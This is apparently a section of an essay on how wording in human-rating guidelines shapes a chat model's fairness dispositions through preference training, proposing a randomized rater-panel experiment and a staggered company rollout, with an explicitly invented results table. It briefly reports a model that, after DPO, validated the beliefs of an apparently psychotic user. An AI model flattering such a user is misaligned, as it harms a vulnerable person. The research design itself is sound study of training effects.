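The study's main objection to attribution is that finding the training pair that most influenced a behaviour doesn't explain why opposing pairs failed to outweigh it. In one case, after DPO, the model validated the beliefs of a user who seemed to be psychotic. In the pair that the activation method ranked highest, the preferred response was an answer and the rejected one was a refusal, while the lowest-ranked pair had the reverse. Any behaviour will have a most influential pair, even a behaviour that the data as a whole discourages.

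The objection is good, but retraining answers part of it. If removing the top-ranked pairs reduces a behaviour by 63%, those pairs mattered, whatever effect the opposing pairs had. Retraining doesn't explain why the top-ranked pairs outweighed the opposing ones. The researchers therefore propose a harder test of understanding, which is to predict from the data alone how a model will change. They describe their results on this test as somewhat inconclusive.

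One of their predictions failed when they trained a model on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, in which the chosen answer is generally safer than the rejected one. The model became less safe because the chosen answers were still worse than what it would have written on its own. Similarly, raters could correctly pick the fairer of two unfair answers thousands of times and still make the model less fair.

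### An experiment with the guideline itself

Attribution methods trace a disposition only as far as the training examples. Finding out whether a guideline caused those examples' labels, and through them the disposition, requires varying the guideline. No published study appears to have done this for fairness with human raters and then trained a chat model on the resulting labels.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate the same set of answers to prompts about gender, then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, averaged over seven base models. Differences between raters can therefore carry over into the trained models. But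 all the raters read the same definitions, so the study did not test the effect of changing the guidelines. Sex and political party also can't be assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected their ratings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by teaching people different criteria and fitting reward functions to their choices, but they used a simple vehicle game. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that a single video about what an AI agent could do significantly shifted people's preferences. The experiments with AI raters trace the effect of a change in text through to the trained model, but they don't involve human raters.

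The missing experiment would join these pieces. Deposit disputes would make a convenient subject.

1. **Write three guidelines** that are identical except for one clause. The control has no fairness clause. The equal-standard version adds "Hold both parties to the same standard of evidence." The protective version adds "Give more protection to the party with less power."
2. **Prepare one set of 10,000 pairs** for all three, with enough contrasting cases for the two clauses to call for different answers. The model to be trained should write both answers in each pair, so that raters can't favour another model's habits by accident and the chosen answers aren't far worse than its own.
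3. **Assign 240 raters at random** to 12 panels of 20, with four panels for each guideline. Every panel judges all 10,000 pairs on the same form.
4. **Train three models on each panel's labels**, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. That makes 36 models.
5. **Run swap tests** on new deposit disputes and on unfamiliar situations, such as a patient against a clinic or a freelancer against a client. Each party should ask equally often and be in the right equally often. The people or models that grade the answers should not know which guideline lies behind them.

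Separate panels are essential because training several models on one panel's labels measures how much results vary between training runs, but not how much they depend on which 20 people were recruited. Suppose panels under the same guideline produce models whose leans vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one panel per guideline, the difference between two guidelines has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a 10-point gap would be weak evidence that the guidelines differ in effect. With four panels per guideline, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Three training runs on each of four panels give 12 models per guideline, the same number Paulo and colleagues trained for each comparison.

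The panels would make 120,000 judgments in all. At two minutes each, these would take 4,000 hours, which at $25 an hour would cost $100,000. That is a lot for a university but very little for a leading AI company. There are probably enough pairs if all of them concern disputes, though He and colleagues used 30,000 pairs to compare instructions for AI raters on general tasks.

The researchers would also have to combine the labels in the same way throughout, because a change at this step could completely hide the guideline's effect. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, training on every individual rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, while training on the majority's verdict lowered it by 0.158. That gap is more than twice as large as the one between men's and women's ratings, perhaps partly because keeping every rating leaves more data to train on.

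### Reading the results

The results in the table are invented. Each figure shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model sided with the weaker party than with the stronger one. The last two columns are alternatives.

| Model | New deposit disputes | Other situations, if the lesson stays narrow | Other situations, if it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5 | 5 | 5 |
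| Control | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Equal standard | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Protective | 27 | 9 | 23 |

In deposit disputes, the model trained with the protective clause leaned 15 points further than the control. The control had itself gained 7 points over the starting model without a fairness clause, so those points must come from something else, such as the raters' own views or the way the answers were written. A developer who compared the protective model only with the starting model would attribute 22 points to the clause instead of 15.

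The clause produced a disposition only if the lean also appears in other situations, such as disputes between patients and clinics. If the lean appears only in deposit disputes, rewriting a few hundred examples might remove it. If it appears more widely, removing deposit disputes from later training would probably not be enough to undo it.

The equal-standard clause could also go wrong. If models trained with it scored −6, favouring landlords, the clause would have overcorrected past equal treatment, perhaps because raters who had it in mind began to distrust any answer that favoured the tenant.

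Researchers should compare the labels before training any model, because the comparison could help explain a null result. If the three groups of raters chose the same answers, the clause did not change their choices. If the labels differed but the models did not, the difference was lost in training, perhaps because the starting model was too hard to change or the penalty for moving away from it was too high. If tiny differences in the labels led to large ones in the models, that would suggest the reward amplified them. And if all the models, including the control, ended up with the same large lean, the cause would be something they shared.

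Two additions would make the experiment more useful. The researchers could give the same three guidelines to an AI rater, which would cost little and show how well existing experiments with AI raters predict how human raters behave. They should also test traits that no guideline mentions, such as sycophancy and refusal. Arora, Schluter and colleagues warn in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that training a model in one value can alter its behaviour on others.

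### Using a dated change inside a company

A company that already revises its guidelines could learn a good deal from those revisions without a new experiment. Simply comparing labels from before and after a revision like Apple's could mislead, though, because other things change over the same months, including the prompts, the raters and the models that write the answers.

Introducing the revision to some teams a few weeks before others would deal with much of this. Suppose the teams that switch first choose the balanced answer in 50% of disputes before the change and 62% after it, while the teams still using the old text go from 51% to 55%. The estimated effect of the revision is

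(62 − 50) − (55 − 51) = 8 percentage points

The estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if the company chooses the early teams at random. The company could then train one model on the early teams' labels and another on the late teams' labels, using labels for the same pairs from the same weeks, and run the swap tests on both models.

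Attribution would also become more informative. After ranking the pairs behind a lean, the company could check whether an unusual share of the top ones date from after the revision. It could then have new raters relabel those pairs, randomly assigning each rater to the old or the new guideline, and train a model on each set of labels. Xiao and Aranguri switched the labels on their top-ranked pairs because the labels looked wrong. Here the company would use the old guideline to determine which labels to switch, so if the lean shrank in one model and not the other, that would suggest the revision itself was responsible.

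Such a test would use real raters, real prompts and a current model, which a university would struggle to match. A company might not want to publish its guidelines or ratings, but it could publish the size of the gap between the two models.
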